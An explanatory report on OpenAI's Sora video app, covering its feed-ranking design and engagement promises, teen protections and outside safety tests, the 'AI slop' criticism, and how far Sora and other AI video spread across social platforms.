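# OpenAI's Sora app: feed design, "AI slop" and concerns about engagement

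## The Sora app and how its feed chose videos

Sora was a social app for making, sharing and watching short AI-generated videos. OpenAI launched it on 30 September 2025 for iPhones in the United States and Canada. It closed the app on 26 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. A user typed a description of a scene, or supplied a photo with no people in it, and the app returned a ten-second clip with sound and speech. The app generated these clips with Sora 2, a model released the same day as the app.

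At first, people needed an invitation to use the app. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported that heavy users of OpenAI's earlier video model and ChatGPT Pro subscribers would get access first, then other paying customers, and eventually everyone. Each user could invite four friends, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's Sora app is real*. Even so, people downloaded the app more than 164,000 times within 72 hours, which put it above ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store, according to *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026).

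Two features made the app social. The first was the cameo, which OpenAI later renamed the "character". A user recorded a short clip of their face and voice, following instructions that confirmed their identity, and the app could then place them in any generated scene. The user decided who else could use the cameo and could delete any video that included it. The second was the remix, which let a user make a new video from someone else's by changing the prompt or adding their own cameo.

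Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had announced a rival called Vibes only days earlier. It was a feed of AI-generated videos inside the Meta AI app. As on Sora, users could make clips from scratch or remix what they saw, for instance by adding music or changing the style. Meta said in *Introducing Vibes* (2025) that the feed would become more personalized over time. Sora stands apart because OpenAI made a promise about how much time people would spend watching, which Meta did not do there.

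Sora's feed looked just like TikTok's and had the same name, "For You", according to a New York Times article reprinted in Oman Observer's *Sora*. NPR's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025) also found the resemblance strong, but noted that users could choose videos by mood. If Sora's feed was a different kind of feed, the difference was in the ranking, which is how software scored the available videos and decided which ones a user saw first.

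### Why watch time is a troublesome target

A ranking system scores each candidate video by predicting something about it, and the choice of what to predict determines much of what people see. A system that predicts how many seconds a user will watch, for example, learns from past behaviour which clips hold people's attention and shows more like them. But watch time doesn't distinguish someone who stays for forty minutes out of enjoyment from someone who stays that long because they cannot put the phone down. A clip that provokes the viewer, or holds back its ending until the last second, can score as well as one the viewer is glad to have seen. People who post videos notice which clips get shown and make more like them.

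Reinforcement learning, which tunes a system by trial and reward, can strengthen this effect. If the reward is session length, the system can learn which sequence of clips keeps a person watching, as well as which single clip they will finish. Continuous scroll, where new videos load without end, removes the points where people might otherwise stop.

Advertising gives companies a reason to leave all this in place, since users see more adverts in longer sessions. The analyst Ben Thompson argued in *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, that short video is addictive enough for Meta to create more advertising space simply by showing users more of it.

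### What OpenAI promised

In its launch post, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI listed doomscrolling, addiction, isolation and "RL-sloptimized feeds" among its concerns. The last phrase combines "RL", short for reinforcement learning, with "slop", a common insult for low-quality AI content. The company said it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed" and had designed the app to maximize creation over consumption. By default, users would see content "heavily biased towards people you follow or interact with", which OpenAI elsewhere called connected content. Among the remaining videos, the feed would prioritize those a user was most likely to use as inspiration for their own. Users would also be able to instruct the feed in ordinary language.

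In the post, OpenAI also blamed many of the problems of other apps on business models that reward decisions at odds with users' wellbeing. It said its only current plan for making money was to let people pay for extra videos when demand exceeded its computing capacity. This matters for the feed's ranking because charging for extra videos gives OpenAI a reason to get people making them, whereas selling adverts would give it a reason to keep people watching. But OpenAI promised only to be open about any change to the plan.

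Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published his own principles for the app in *Sora 2*, a post on his personal blog. He wrote that users should be able to tell the feed if they want to feel relaxed or energized, see only one subject, or watch for only a certain amount of time. He expected detailed control in natural language to arrive "eventually", and was more cautious than OpenAI's launch post, which presented such algorithms as already developed. He also wrote that people are "natural-born creators" and that making things matters to their satisfaction. He set a test of whether most users would feel better off after six months.

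Altman's most ambitious principle was that Sora should learn a user's true goals and help achieve them. It would show motivating fitness videos to someone who wanted to get fit and teach business skills to someone who wanted to start a business. But if a user truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", he wrote, "then ok, we'll help you with that". He added that OpenAI wanted people to feel their time was well spent and did not want to be paternalistic about what that meant.

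PC Gamer's *OpenAI's new video generation tool Sora 2 is here* called this a "shrugging off of responsibility" and "fairly nihilistic". Altman's position has some merit, because a company that overrides what adults ask for in the name of their real interests takes on a great deal of authority over them. But his concession exposes a gap in the launch claims. User control protects people from a feed that puts the company's interests above theirs, but it does much less for people whose requests are themselves compulsive. Worries about doomscrolling are usually about those people.

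### From signals to a ranked feed

OpenAI's fullest account of the ranking is *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026). The page is dated 3 February 2026, but the launch post already linked to a page of that name, and much of the wording was public from the start. Digital Watch's *How OpenAI designs Sora's recommendation feed for creativity and safety* summarized an earlier version with the same principles and the same kinds of signals. At launch, OpenAI's examples of engagement signals were views, likes, comments and remixes. By February it had added to the list instructions to "see less content like this", which let users correct the feed without relying on it to respond when they scrolled past a video.

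OpenAI began filtering videos before ranking them. Every video on the feed came from its own model, so the company could refuse a prompt or block a finished clip before anyone posted it, which a platform for filmed video cannot do. Automated tools then scanned what users had posted, and human reviewers checked reports and looked over activity on the feed. OpenAI said it might remove violence, bullying and, more unusually, "low quality content where the primary purpose is engagement bait", meaning posts made mainly to harvest reactions. Without such a rule, a ranking system that counts likes and comments will tend to reward bait. The rule is difficult to apply because it depends on the purpose of a post, and OpenAI gave no test for that on the page.

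For the videos that remained, OpenAI listed five groups of signals that it might use to personalize the feed:

- the user's activity on Sora, including posts, follows, likes, comments and remixes, along with a general location such as a city
- the user's ChatGPT history, unless they had switched this off in Sora's settings
- engagement with the video, such as views, likes, comments, remixes and requests to see less of the same
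- facts about the author, such as follower count, other posts and how those posts had performed
- safety, meaning whether the post broke the rules or was inappropriate

The system used these signals to predict whether a video was something the user "may like to see and riff off of". Most feeds try to estimate whether someone will like seeing a video. OpenAI's claim to be different rested on the second prediction, whether the user would riff on the video by remixing it or making a new one inspired by it. The ranking then favoured connected content over videos from strangers.

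Finally, users could steer the feed's ranking by typing what they were in the mood for. OpenAI said it had built this feature on its existing large language models, which can interpret a request such as "calm videos about the sea" without a menu of fixed categories. The company did not explain how the system weighed such a request against everything else it had recorded about the user.

Many of the signals on this list are standard in social apps, including follows, likes, comments, views and the author's popularity. Follower counts can favour accounts that are already successful, which fits poorly with the idea of an app where everyone creates. The list did not mention how long a user spent on each clip, a signal closely associated with TikTok, but OpenAI introduced its examples with "such as" and "may include", so the omission does not rule it out. Using viewing time would not have broken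 the launch promise, because a system can treat it as evidence of what someone likes without aiming to increase it.

The feed's choices therefore depended on how the system combined its predictions, and OpenAI did not publish the weights it used. An invented example shows how much the weights matter. The feed must choose between two videos for one user. The user is expected to watch video A for 25 seconds and has a 2% chance of remixing it. For video B, the figures are 8 seconds and 8%. Each video's score is the expected seconds of viewing plus the probability of a remix multiplied by a weight, *w*. This weight is the number of seconds of viewing that the system treats as equal in value to one remix.

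| Weight on a remix (*w*) | Score of video A | Score of video B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 8 | A |
| 200 | 25 + 4 = 29 | 8 + 16 = 24 | A |
| 400 | 25 + 8 = 33 | 8 + 32 = 40 | B |

The feed ranks the video that people build on above the one that people watch only if the weight is more than about 283. At lower weights, the video that people watch ranks first, even though creation adds substantially to the score. The bias towards connected content would also affect the order. At a weight of 200, a bonus of more than 5 points for coming from a friend would lift video B above video A.

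OpenAI could truthfully have said that all of these versions took creation into account, but only some would have put creation ahead of watching. Nobody outside the company could see which kind it was running or whether it later changed the numbers.

### The case that people would create

The team's best defence of its intentions came from Thomas Dimson, an engineering lead on Sora who had spent about seven years at Instagram and worked on its early ranking. In a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, he explained why Instagram had stopped showing posts in order of time. Each new post went to the top of all the poster's followers' feeds, so the accounts that posted most dominated them. A user who followed National Geographic might see twenty of its posts before a friend's one photo of a coffee. Instagram chose to reorder the feed instead of leaving users to unfollow such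 accounts. Dimson said that in early tests this showed people more from those they cared about and led them to post more.

As Instagram later opened its feed to more content from strangers and pressure from advertising grew, the company had what Dimson called a natural incentive to optimize for "blind consumption". More passive scrolling also encouraged people to create less. He thought Sora could avoid this because its technology made everyone a potential creator, so the feed could aim to inspire them.

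Dimson's history supports OpenAI's choice of goal, since it shows that ranking can serve friendships and creation when a company wants it to. But it gives less reason to expect that Sora would have kept to that goal. Instagram's ranking also began as a way to show people their friends' posts, and by his own account commercial pressure helped move it away from that. Sora would have faced similar pressure as soon as users had seen everything their friends had made and the feed had to show them something else.

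Rohan Sahai, who led the product team, said in the same interview that almost everyone who got past the invitation stage made a video on their first day. When they came back, they created something about 70% of the time, and 30% of people posted to the feed. He put total output at almost seven million generations a day. Sahai also described features meant to interrupt passive viewing, such as a prompt that sometimes appeared in the feed after a user had watched several videos on a theme, suggesting that they try making one. He contrasted Sora with casinos, where the layout keeps visitors from ever having to stop and make a decision.

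These figures are striking for a social app, and they are evidence that Sora made it easier to make videos. They are weaker evidence about the feed. Nearly everyone who installs a new video generator will try it once, however the feed ranks videos. The 70% figure covers only visits by people who returned, so it leaves out everyone who lost interest. It also doesn't measure how users divided their time, since a person who makes one clip and then watches two hundred counts as a creator on that visit. Sahai took the numbers as a sign that optimizing for creation was working, but a free and entertaining model could have produced much the same result with an ordinary feed.

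It was also unclear how long the enthusiasm would last, since most people who post videos find only a handful of viewers and may have little reason to continue once the novelty has gone. In early use, a typed request to change the feed appeared to last only for the current session, with no place for users to save standing instructions and no way to see what the system had concluded about their tastes. A user who wanted a permanently different feed would have had to repeat the request every session, while the app went on recording their clicks automatically.

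Thompson was sceptical of Sora just after launch. He cited the 90/9/1 rule, an old rule of thumb that 90% of internet users consume, 9% edit or distribute, and 1% create. He thought YouTube's AI tools served the 1%, Sora the 9% and Vibes the 90%. He preferred Vibes. Sora felt like "a parlor trick" to him, and he quickly tired of its feed.

About a week later he changed his mind. The App Store charts showed that far more people wanted Sora than Vibes, and people who loved Sora told him that they mainly enjoyed making videos. In Stratechery he asked how much the 90/9/1 rule reflected human nature and how much it reflected the difficulty of creating anything. If few people make videos because it takes equipment, skill and time, a tool that removes those obstacles could change the proportions. He also thought that Instagram, which now drew its videos from everywhere, had left room for an app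 built around friends, and that Sora gave those friends the means to make something worth watching.

This is a good argument against treating the rule as fixed, and Sahai's 30% posting rate would have broken it by a wide margin if it had held. But a week of charts is better evidence of curiosity than of habit. Thompson's account also complicates the contrast between watching and making videos that OpenAI's promise relied on, because the people he heard from were losing "surprisingly large amounts of time" to making them. A feed that moves users from watching to generating doesn't necessarily reduce the time they spend on it.

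Not all users welcomed every remix. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025), an early study of what Sora users said about the app, describes people guarding their prompts, accusing one another of plagiarism and arguing about the ethics of remixing. A ranking system that rewards videos for being remixed would still count a disputed remix in the original video's favor. OpenAI added another incentive of this kind in late October, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds character cameos and video stitching to its Sora generator* (2025). It introduced a cameo leaderboard that ranked people by how often others put them into videos, which rewards fame as well as creation.

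### Leaving the app

At first, users could not easily leave Sora. Shortly after launch, a user named Paul Yacoubian tried to delete his Sora account and was warned that this would also delete his ChatGPT account and all its history. Mezha's *It is impossible to delete a Sora account* reported that this applied to anyone who used the same email address or phone number for both services, and that people who went ahead could not use either to register again. People who relied on ChatGPT for work therefore had a strong reason to keep their Sora accounts. The link between accounts also let OpenAI use ChatGPT history to personalize the Sora feed, though users could turn this off in the settings.

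OpenAI later relaxed its ban on returning after deleting an account. According to OpenAI's *How to delete your account*, a person who deletes their account can open a new one with the same email address after 30 days, and in most cases can also reuse their phone number. The old account and its history still cannot be recovered. The current instructions no longer mention Sora, and it remains unclear whether users could ever delete Sora alone while the app was running.

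## Protections for teenagers and controls for parents

Parents managed a teenager's Sora settings from inside ChatGPT. OpenAI automatically applied some protections to every account it treated as a teenager's. It offered others only to parents who connected their own ChatGPT account to their child's, so teenagers whose parents didn't know about the controls got only the automatic protections.

OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) lists the automatic protections for teenagers. Sora limited mature content more strictly for them, did not recommend their profiles to adults, and did not let adults message them first. By default, it also limited "how much they can continuously scroll". OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), a technical account of the model's risks and safeguards, adds that the company would restrict how others could use a teenager's likeness and apply tighter checks whenever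 its software detected a possible minor in an uploaded image or a cameo.

Parents could change the settings for feed personalization, direct messages and continuous scroll. In a 30 September update to *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI described the scroll setting as control over "whether there is an uninterrupted feed of content while scrolling".

| Feature | Default on a teen account | What a linked parent could do |
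|---|---|---|
| Mature content | Stricter limits | No Sora setting |
| Profile recommendations | Hidden from adults | No Sora setting |
| Direct messages | Adults could not start a conversation | Turn messages off |
| Continuous scroll | Limited | Control whether the feed ran uninterrupted |
| Choice of videos | Personalized | Switch to a non-personalized feed |

Since the scroll limit was already on, that switch mainly let parents lift it. The non-personalized feed was a more useful option, but OpenAI did not explain how it ordered the videos there. Turning off personalization would presumably stop the system from using a teenager's own likes and ChatGPT history, but the system could still have favoured videos that many other people had watched and liked.

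### Linking accounts and establishing age

To use these settings, a parent first had to invite the teenager, who had to accept. Teenagers could also invite a parent. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a linked teenager can see the settings but cannot change the ones the parent manages. Either person can end the link at any time. If the teenager does so, OpenAI notifies the parent, who can no longer manage the settings.

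The automatic protections did not require a linked parent account, but OpenAI had to know that the user was a teenager. Good Morning America's *What parents need to know about Sora* (2025) reported that OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission. In the system card, OpenAI promised stricter moderation for users "we believe may be under the age of 18". It did not explain how it would identify these users, and it said it was still investing in age prediction. It told parents that, until that system was ready, linking accounts would be the most effective way to make sure teenagers got the version of ChatGPT meant for them.

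OpenAI began using age prediction on ChatGPT on 20 January 2026, sixteen weeks after Sora's launch. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a user is under 18 from the age they gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day when they are active and how they use the service over time. When the company is unsure, it applies the teen settings. An adult who is wrongly given these settings can remove them by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification service.

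The announcement did not mention Sora. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, an undated comparison of adult and teen accounts, lists age prediction and Sora's teen defaults in the same table. This suggests that Sora eventually used ChatGPT's estimate of a user's age, but OpenAI did not say so directly.

Teenagers could get around these protections by claiming to be adults when they signed up, or by using an adult's account. Tom's Guide's *I don't want my child sexting with ChatGPT* describes how a mother discovered that her 11-year-old son had been making football videos with Sora 2 through her account. He was below the minimum age, but Sora would have had little reason to treat the account as a child's.

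Sora's parental settings relied on the same account link as ChatGPT's, which had weaknesses. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that assesses media and technology for families, observed that ChatGPT's controls work only when parents know about them, take the time to link accounts and get their teenager's permission. Bark's *Is Sora Safe?*, a review by a company that sells parental-control software, noted that people could use Sora without a ChatGPT account, which left parents with nothing to link. A teenager with a linked account could also open another one using a different email address, as experts told Consumer Reports about ChatGPT. This is harder for a parent to spot than unlinking, because the original link stays in place and OpenAI has no reason to send a notice.

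Teenagers whose accounts were not linked to a parent's missed only the settings a parent might have chosen. A teenager mistaken for an adult also lost the automatic protections, including the scroll limit. Even in that case, OpenAI intended at launch to provide some protection by keeping the public feed suitable for teenagers no matter who was watching.

### How OpenAI's wording changed

In the system card, OpenAI wrote that "regardless of the user's age" its classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) would try to keep the public feed within its policies for under-18s. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 should therefore still have seen a feed meant to suit teenagers. *Launching Sora responsibly* also describes the feed as "designed to be appropriate for teens". OpenAI edited that page after launch, since it uses the later name for cameos, but the system card shows that this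 was the original design.

By 3 February 2026, *The Sora feed philosophy* described the feed differently, as "appropriate for all Sora users", and said that OpenAI filtered out potentially harmful, unsafe or age-inappropriate content for teen accounts. *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) repeats this. The two descriptions are compatible, since teenagers are users too, but an extra filter for teenagers is useful only if the general feed may contain videos that they should not see. If OpenAI did relax the general feed, a teenager with an adult account lost the one safeguard that had not depended on age. OpenAI gave no reason for the new wording, but it had started predicting ages on ChatGPT two weeks before the date on the February page, which may have made it more willing to treat teenagers and adults separately.

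OpenAI published *Creating with Sora safely* on 23 March 2026, 34 days before it closed the app. The text reads as an update on a continuing product and does not discuss closing Sora. It introduced a way to make videos from photos of family and friends, with stricter limits on pictures of children. It mostly repeated the promises about teenagers that OpenAI had made at launch.

The wording on scrolling also varied. OpenAI promised "limits" on continuous scroll both at launch and in March 2026, whereas *Strong Teen Safety Protections* states that "infinite scroll is off by default". Both could describe the same feature, such as a feed that stops after a certain number of videos and asks whether the user wants to continue. They could also describe different features, since a limit might cap a teenager's total scrolling for the day, while a feed without infinite scroll might only require a tap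 to load each new batch, with no cap on the number of batches.

OpenAI gave no number in any of these documents. Mitchell (2026) noted in *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards on likeness & teens* that the company had not specified the thresholds when it restated the limits in March. The number greatly affects how long a teenager can watch before a pause. If every clip lasts ten seconds, a pause after 20 clips comes within three and a half minutes, while a pause after 360 comes after an hour. Parents had no way of knowing what the limit was, or whether their child could dismiss the pause and keep watching.

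### What happened when researchers used Sora as teenagers

Common Sense Media published its assessment of Sora on 23 October 2025, just over three weeks after launch. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes the general method. Researchers map a product's features and then test it while playing a range of teenagers, "from curious to vulnerable to provocative". They judge the product against eight principles and set a risk level by combining how likely a harm is with how serious it would be. The risk level is a judgement and does not measure how often the safeguards fail.

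Common Sense Media gave Sora its "Unacceptable Risk" rating and recommended that teenagers not use it. It assessed ChatGPT at the same time and rated it "High Risk". It found that Sora would produce light-hearted videos about suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and risky behaviour, with no warnings or crisis resources. It judged Sora's safety systems much weaker than ChatGPT's, even on teen accounts. It also found that friends could make videos of a teenager in situations the teenager had never agreed to, and could easily get around the measures meant to prevent downloads.

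Parents could only change the three settings. They could not see what their child was making, check who had access to their child's cameo or receive alerts about worrying material. ChatGPT's parental controls, which don't show parents their child's conversations, already included alerts for signs that a teenager might be considering self-harm. There is a case for not letting parents inspect everything a 16-year-old makes, but an alert about serious danger is much less intrusive.

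Common Sense Media's verdict carries some weight because the organization was willing to work with OpenAI. It had advised the company on parental controls, and less than four weeks before the verdict, OpenAI's own announcement quoted Robbie Torney, who leads Common Sense Media's AI programmes, calling them "a good starting point". In January 2026 the two organizations backed the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, a proposed California ballot measure. According to Common Sense Media (2026), it would require AI companies to use technology to establish users' ages and to undergo independent safety audits.

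Ekō, a group that campaigns for corporate accountability, tested teen accounts by registering four new ones to boys and girls aged 13 and 14, according to Futurism's *OpenAI's Sora Is Letting Teens Generate Videos of School Shootings*. Its researchers used simple prompts to make 22 harmful videos, including scenes of teenagers using drugs and carrying guns in school hallways. Ekō's *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) reported that some prompts that did not mention race produced videos of Black boys as armed or aggressive.

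The feed also showed the teen accounts antisemitic caricatures, racist memes and violent animations within minutes of sign-up, according to Ekō. This is the more damaging finding for OpenAI because the accounts only had to view the feed, whereas a determined researcher can usually get a video generator to produce something unpleasant. OpenAI had said it would apply its under-18 policies to the public feed for all users, and it could check each video both when the model made it and when a user posted it. The examples show that the filters let such videos through, but they do not all point to a fault in the personalized ranking, since some may have come from the "Latest" page, which Futurism mentions alongside "For You".

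Ekō's test can establish that a failure is possible, but it is weaker evidence of how often failures happened, because Ekō used only four accounts and was looking for failures. flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Sora 2*, a fiercely critical blog post, cites a 61% success rate from Ekō's report. If that figure and the 22 videos come from the same set of attempts, the researchers tried about 36 prompts, which is too few for a precise estimate. The post also says harmful recommendations appeared within three hours of browsing, which is less alarming than "within minutes".

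OpenAI's own tests produced much better results. The company reported in its system card that its safeguards caught 99.7% of unsafe videos involving self-harm, 95.1% of those involving violence and gore, and 96.8% of those involving extremism or hate. To get these figures, it collected thousands of prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, ran them through a version of the model that did not refuse requests, and checked how many of the unsafe results its filters would block. The sample was far larger than Ekō's, but OpenAI decided what counted as unsafe, and it published no separate figures for teen accounts or for drug use, which appeared in several of Ekō's videos. High average scores also do not rule out the failures that Ekō found.

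Sora may still have been safer than its competitors. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that combats antisemitism, tried 50 antisemitic, extremist or otherwise hateful prompts on four video generators. Sora 2 had the best content moderation, according to ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*. The test covered what people could generate, so it is weak evidence of what a teenager would come across in Sora's feed.

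When ABC News asked about Sora's safety features in November 2025, two weeks before Ekō published its findings, OpenAI referred it to the company's website. Futurism's article on Ekō's test included no response from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* did not address the critics' findings either, and it contained no external evaluation data, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*.

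### The scroll limit went untested

These tests covered harmful content. Compulsive scrolling is a separate problem that better filters would not solve, since a teenager can spend a whole evening watching videos that break no rules. A scroll limit could address that, but it would not make the videos safer.

Common Sense Media's method includes assessing whether a product creates "dependence or addiction to continued use". When it announced its Sora rating, the organization also criticized ChatGPT for continuing conversations indefinitely, without natural stopping points. It listed a limit on continuous scrolling among Sora's parental settings but reported no test of whether the limit worked. Ekō's published findings cover what the teen accounts made and saw, but not whether the feed ever made them stop scrolling.

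This leaves a gap in the evidence about the protection most relevant to OpenAI's promise on time spent. The scroll limit was the only teen default that directly restricted watching, regardless of how the feed ranked videos. Someone could easily have tested it by scrolling on a teen account until the feed stopped, counting the clips and trying to continue. Now that the app has closed, only OpenAI's records could show how often the limit interrupted teenagers and what they did next.

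## The "AI slop" criticism and unease among OpenAI staff

Many of Sora's early critics objected to the videos themselves, so better filters and a working scroll limit would not have satisfied them. When OpenAI announced the app on X, complaints about mindless AI content made up the largest group of replies. The most-liked one read "Finally, pure slop", according to Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora*.

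AI slop is low-quality AI-generated content produced in quantity. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) trace the word "slop" to around 1400, with roots in Old English words for dung and slime. It later came to mean animal feed and refuse. From about 2010, people on anonymous forums such as 4chan used it for films and other culture they thought lazy and formulaic, and internet users applied it to AI images once generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out. In June 2025, Cambridge Dictionary added a sense covering "content on the internet that is of very low quality", especially when AI creates it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, had been promoting "enshittification", the writer Cory Doctorow's word for the decay of online platforms, but accepted that "AI slop" was gaining ground as a slightly politer term.

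People disagree about what counts as "AI slop". Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the phrase, written between January 2023 and the week after Sora's launch. Users complained of merged bodies, garbled signs and stories that made no sense, but some insisted that good AI work was not slop. Sora 2 handled bodies, movement and sound much better than earlier models, so its videos had fewer visible defects than most that came before, and critics who called them slop had other objections.

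Sora drew at least four criticisms: that its videos were worthless, that a feed of them would be more compulsive than existing short video, that they would crowd out human work and weaken trust in real footage, and that building the app betrayed OpenAI's mission. A person can consistently accept any one of these and reject the rest.

### Were the videos worthless?

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns against AI companies' use of creative work without permission, wrote a post dismissing the app as nothing but slop. In it, he also accused OpenAI of designing Sora to be addictive and training it on other people's videos. He was among the critics who warned of feeds full of pointless videos, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI would shut down Sora app*.

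The investor and writer M.G. Siegler (2025), in *Sora's Slop Hits Different*, replied that much of Sora's content was really funny. He had expected an AI social network to offer cute pandas eating ice cream, which is roughly how he saw Vibes, and thought people would lose interest after five seconds of scrolling. Sora's clips, by contrast, featured his friends or contained jokes about the real world. Ben Thompson granted in Stratechery that a lot of AI content would be terrible, but he compared Sora to GarageBand, Apple's music-making app. He still regards GarageBand as a gift to the amateurs who use it, even though the many hours of recordings they have made are mostly bad.

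In these replies, much of a video's value comes from the person who made it and the friends who appear in it. Justine Moore, a venture investor, defended Sora on this basis. She saw it as a social network like early Instagram, where people would watch clips because they knew the people in them, and thought that more promising than competing with TikTok for the best content. Her argument holds even if the videos don't interest strangers, provided the feed has enough friends in it, but early feeds often looked different. Axios' *AI video's empty new world* described one full of Jesuses, SpongeBobs, dogs driving cars and jokes about Altman, who had let anyone use his cameo.

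Launch week was a hard test of Moore's idea because few people's friends had invitations yet. *Sora never understood what makes social media work*, which Fast Company Middle East published after OpenAI announced the closure, raises a more lasting problem, arguing that social media depends on "the pretense of reality". Even a flattering holiday photo tells you something about a friend's life, whereas a clip of the same friend wrestling a bear is only as good as its joke, and most people can't be funny consistently.

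Andy Masley offered a different defence in *Slop implies capability*. He called his favourite Sora clip, of a horse riding skateboards, obviously slop and "a meaningless short video", but also a sign of remarkable ability, because the model had learned from video alone how hooves should move. That is a good reason to admire Sora 2 but not to build a feed around it, since OpenAI could have released the model as a tool without the social network.

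### Was an AI feed more compulsive?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised the video generator but deplored the app. He thought automatically curated short video was already far worse for people than television, and argued that AI-made video would be even worse if a company optimized it hard enough for the usual engagement measures. This is plausible because a feed of filmed clips can only choose among things people have filmed, while AI can easily generate many more variations on whatever holds a viewer's attention, and ranking software can pick the most effective.

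Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee with a large following on X, called the alarm about short video a moral panic. He had some sympathy for the older criticism that video corrupts public life more than text does, but he wasn't sure that short clips were much worse than watching television for hours, or that AI slop was worse than human slop. Mowshowitz answered that television was a poor example of a false alarm, because its critics had been largely right that it would displace other activities and expose children to commercial manipulation. He conceded that nobody had a controlled experiment that could settle how much harm short video does.

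Roon also thought a feed of AI videos alone was a worse product than one that mixed them with human work. If he was right, people should find the AI-only feed easier to put down. The rapid fall in Sora's use supports him, at least for typical users, though it is weak evidence about the minority who may have struggled to stop. Mowshowitz's prediction was about a feed tuned hard for engagement, which OpenAI said it was not building, so the fall in use does not refute him.

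### Crowding out and trust

Jose Marichal, a political scientist at California Lutheran University, worried less about Sora's effect on its users than about its effect on everyone else. He told O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI says it's worried about 'doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds'*, that his own feeds already contained fake disaster reports and a housecat riding a wild animal, as if filmed by a doorbell camera. He did not blame people for watching such videos, but he thought it dangerous for them to dominate what people see, because citizens need mostly true information to govern themselves. Without it, he said, people become either sceptical of everything or far too certain. Marcus feared more broadly that AI material would overwhelm everything else on the internet.

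AI videos crowd out human work by taking up viewers' time, which requires a great many videos, but far fewer are enough to create distrust. Once people know that convincing fakes are easy to make, they have a reason to doubt real footage, and a politician caught on camera can call the recording fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Solomon Messing of New York University told NPR that "we might be in the era where seeing is not believing". Daisy Soderberg-Rivkin, a former trust and safety manager at TikTok, said in NPR's *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal'* (2025) that she worried less about a deepfake swinging an election than about "a baseline erosion of trust".

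Thompson had a good answer for Sora's own feed. He found AI videos on ordinary platforms tiring because he constantly had to work out whether they were real. In an app where everything is openly artificial, viewers can stop checking. He also expected human-made content to survive, though perhaps with less of people's time. Mowshowitz doubted that better fakes would do much for propaganda, since people who want to believe something will accept flimsy evidence for it. But he noticed that after Sora's release he no longer assumed the videos he came across were real. Even if he is right about propaganda, the liar's dividend may still be a concern, because it works on careful viewers too.

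### Did Sora flood other platforms?

Thompson's answer holds only while the videos stay inside the app, but users could download clips and post them on TikTok, Instagram Reels or YouTube Shorts. Other accounts then collected popular clips and reposted them. Axios had predicted on 2 October 2025 that Sora's hits would spread to other platforms and mix with real footage. By 10 October, NPR was describing them as flooding TikTok and Reels.

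The surge seems to have been short. *OpenAI's Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since*, a Sherwood News article by Broderick and Bumas, tracked reposts because the Sora app did not publish engagement totals. Accounts such as @bestsoravids on Instagram had millions of views, but their most successful posts all came from the first week or two after launch, and @bestsoravids stopped posting within weeks. In the first half of December, only 20 YouTube videos tagged #sora or #sora2 reached a million views.

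That count misses any clip posted without the hashtag, and someone passing off a fake as real footage would leave it out. It may also include videos unrelated to the app, since Sora is a common Japanese name. Because it includes only popular videos, it also misses clips with a few hundred views each, and thousands of those could together fill a good part of a feed. The count is therefore stronger evidence that Sora videos were no longer going viral than that they had disappeared.

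Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, crawled Sora's public feed for 54 days between February and April 2026 and recorded 3.3 million videos, a rate of about 22 million a year. Published figures for six other video generators add up to about 6.2 billion videos a year, including 3.8 billion from Grok Imagine. Sora's public videos equal less than half a percent of that total.

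The comparison somewhat understates Sora's share of AI video, because the other companies' figures include generated videos that nobody posted. It also uses data from the app's last months. At the rate the Sora team gave soon after launch, almost seven million generations a day, the app would have made about 2.5 billion videos in a year, placing it among the largest sources. Sora may therefore have contributed heavily to AI video in the autumn of 2025, but it was a minor supplier by the following spring.

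AI video kept spreading without it. In May 2026, the month after Sora closed, researchers at Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing tools, opened a new TikTok account and recorded the first 500 videos it received. They classed 294 of them, or 59%, as AI slop, according to Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*. They also checked 10,742 videos under popular tags and found large differences between subjects:

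| TikTok category | Share classed as AI slop |
|---|---|
| Kids | 57.4% |
| Science and education | 35.0% |
| Health | 33.8% |
| History | 33.5% |
| Fitness | 1.6% |
| Music | 1.5% |
| Fashion | 1.3% |

The 59% comes from one account with no viewing history, so it does not describe what an established user sees. Kapwing also counted any video with obviously AI-generated visuals as slop, a definition that covers every video on Sora. Its figures are therefore a better guide to how common AI video is than to how bad it is.

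The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* reported that an earlier Kapwing test found 104 AI-generated videos among the first 500 Shorts. There were none in the first 16, but the share then rose. Only Google knows whether its ranking favoured these videos or reflected how many people were uploading them. Figures for other kinds of post are lower on average but vary widely. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reported that GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, had flagged 18% of the 43 million social media posts it scanned from mid-July, and 42% of those on LinkedIn.

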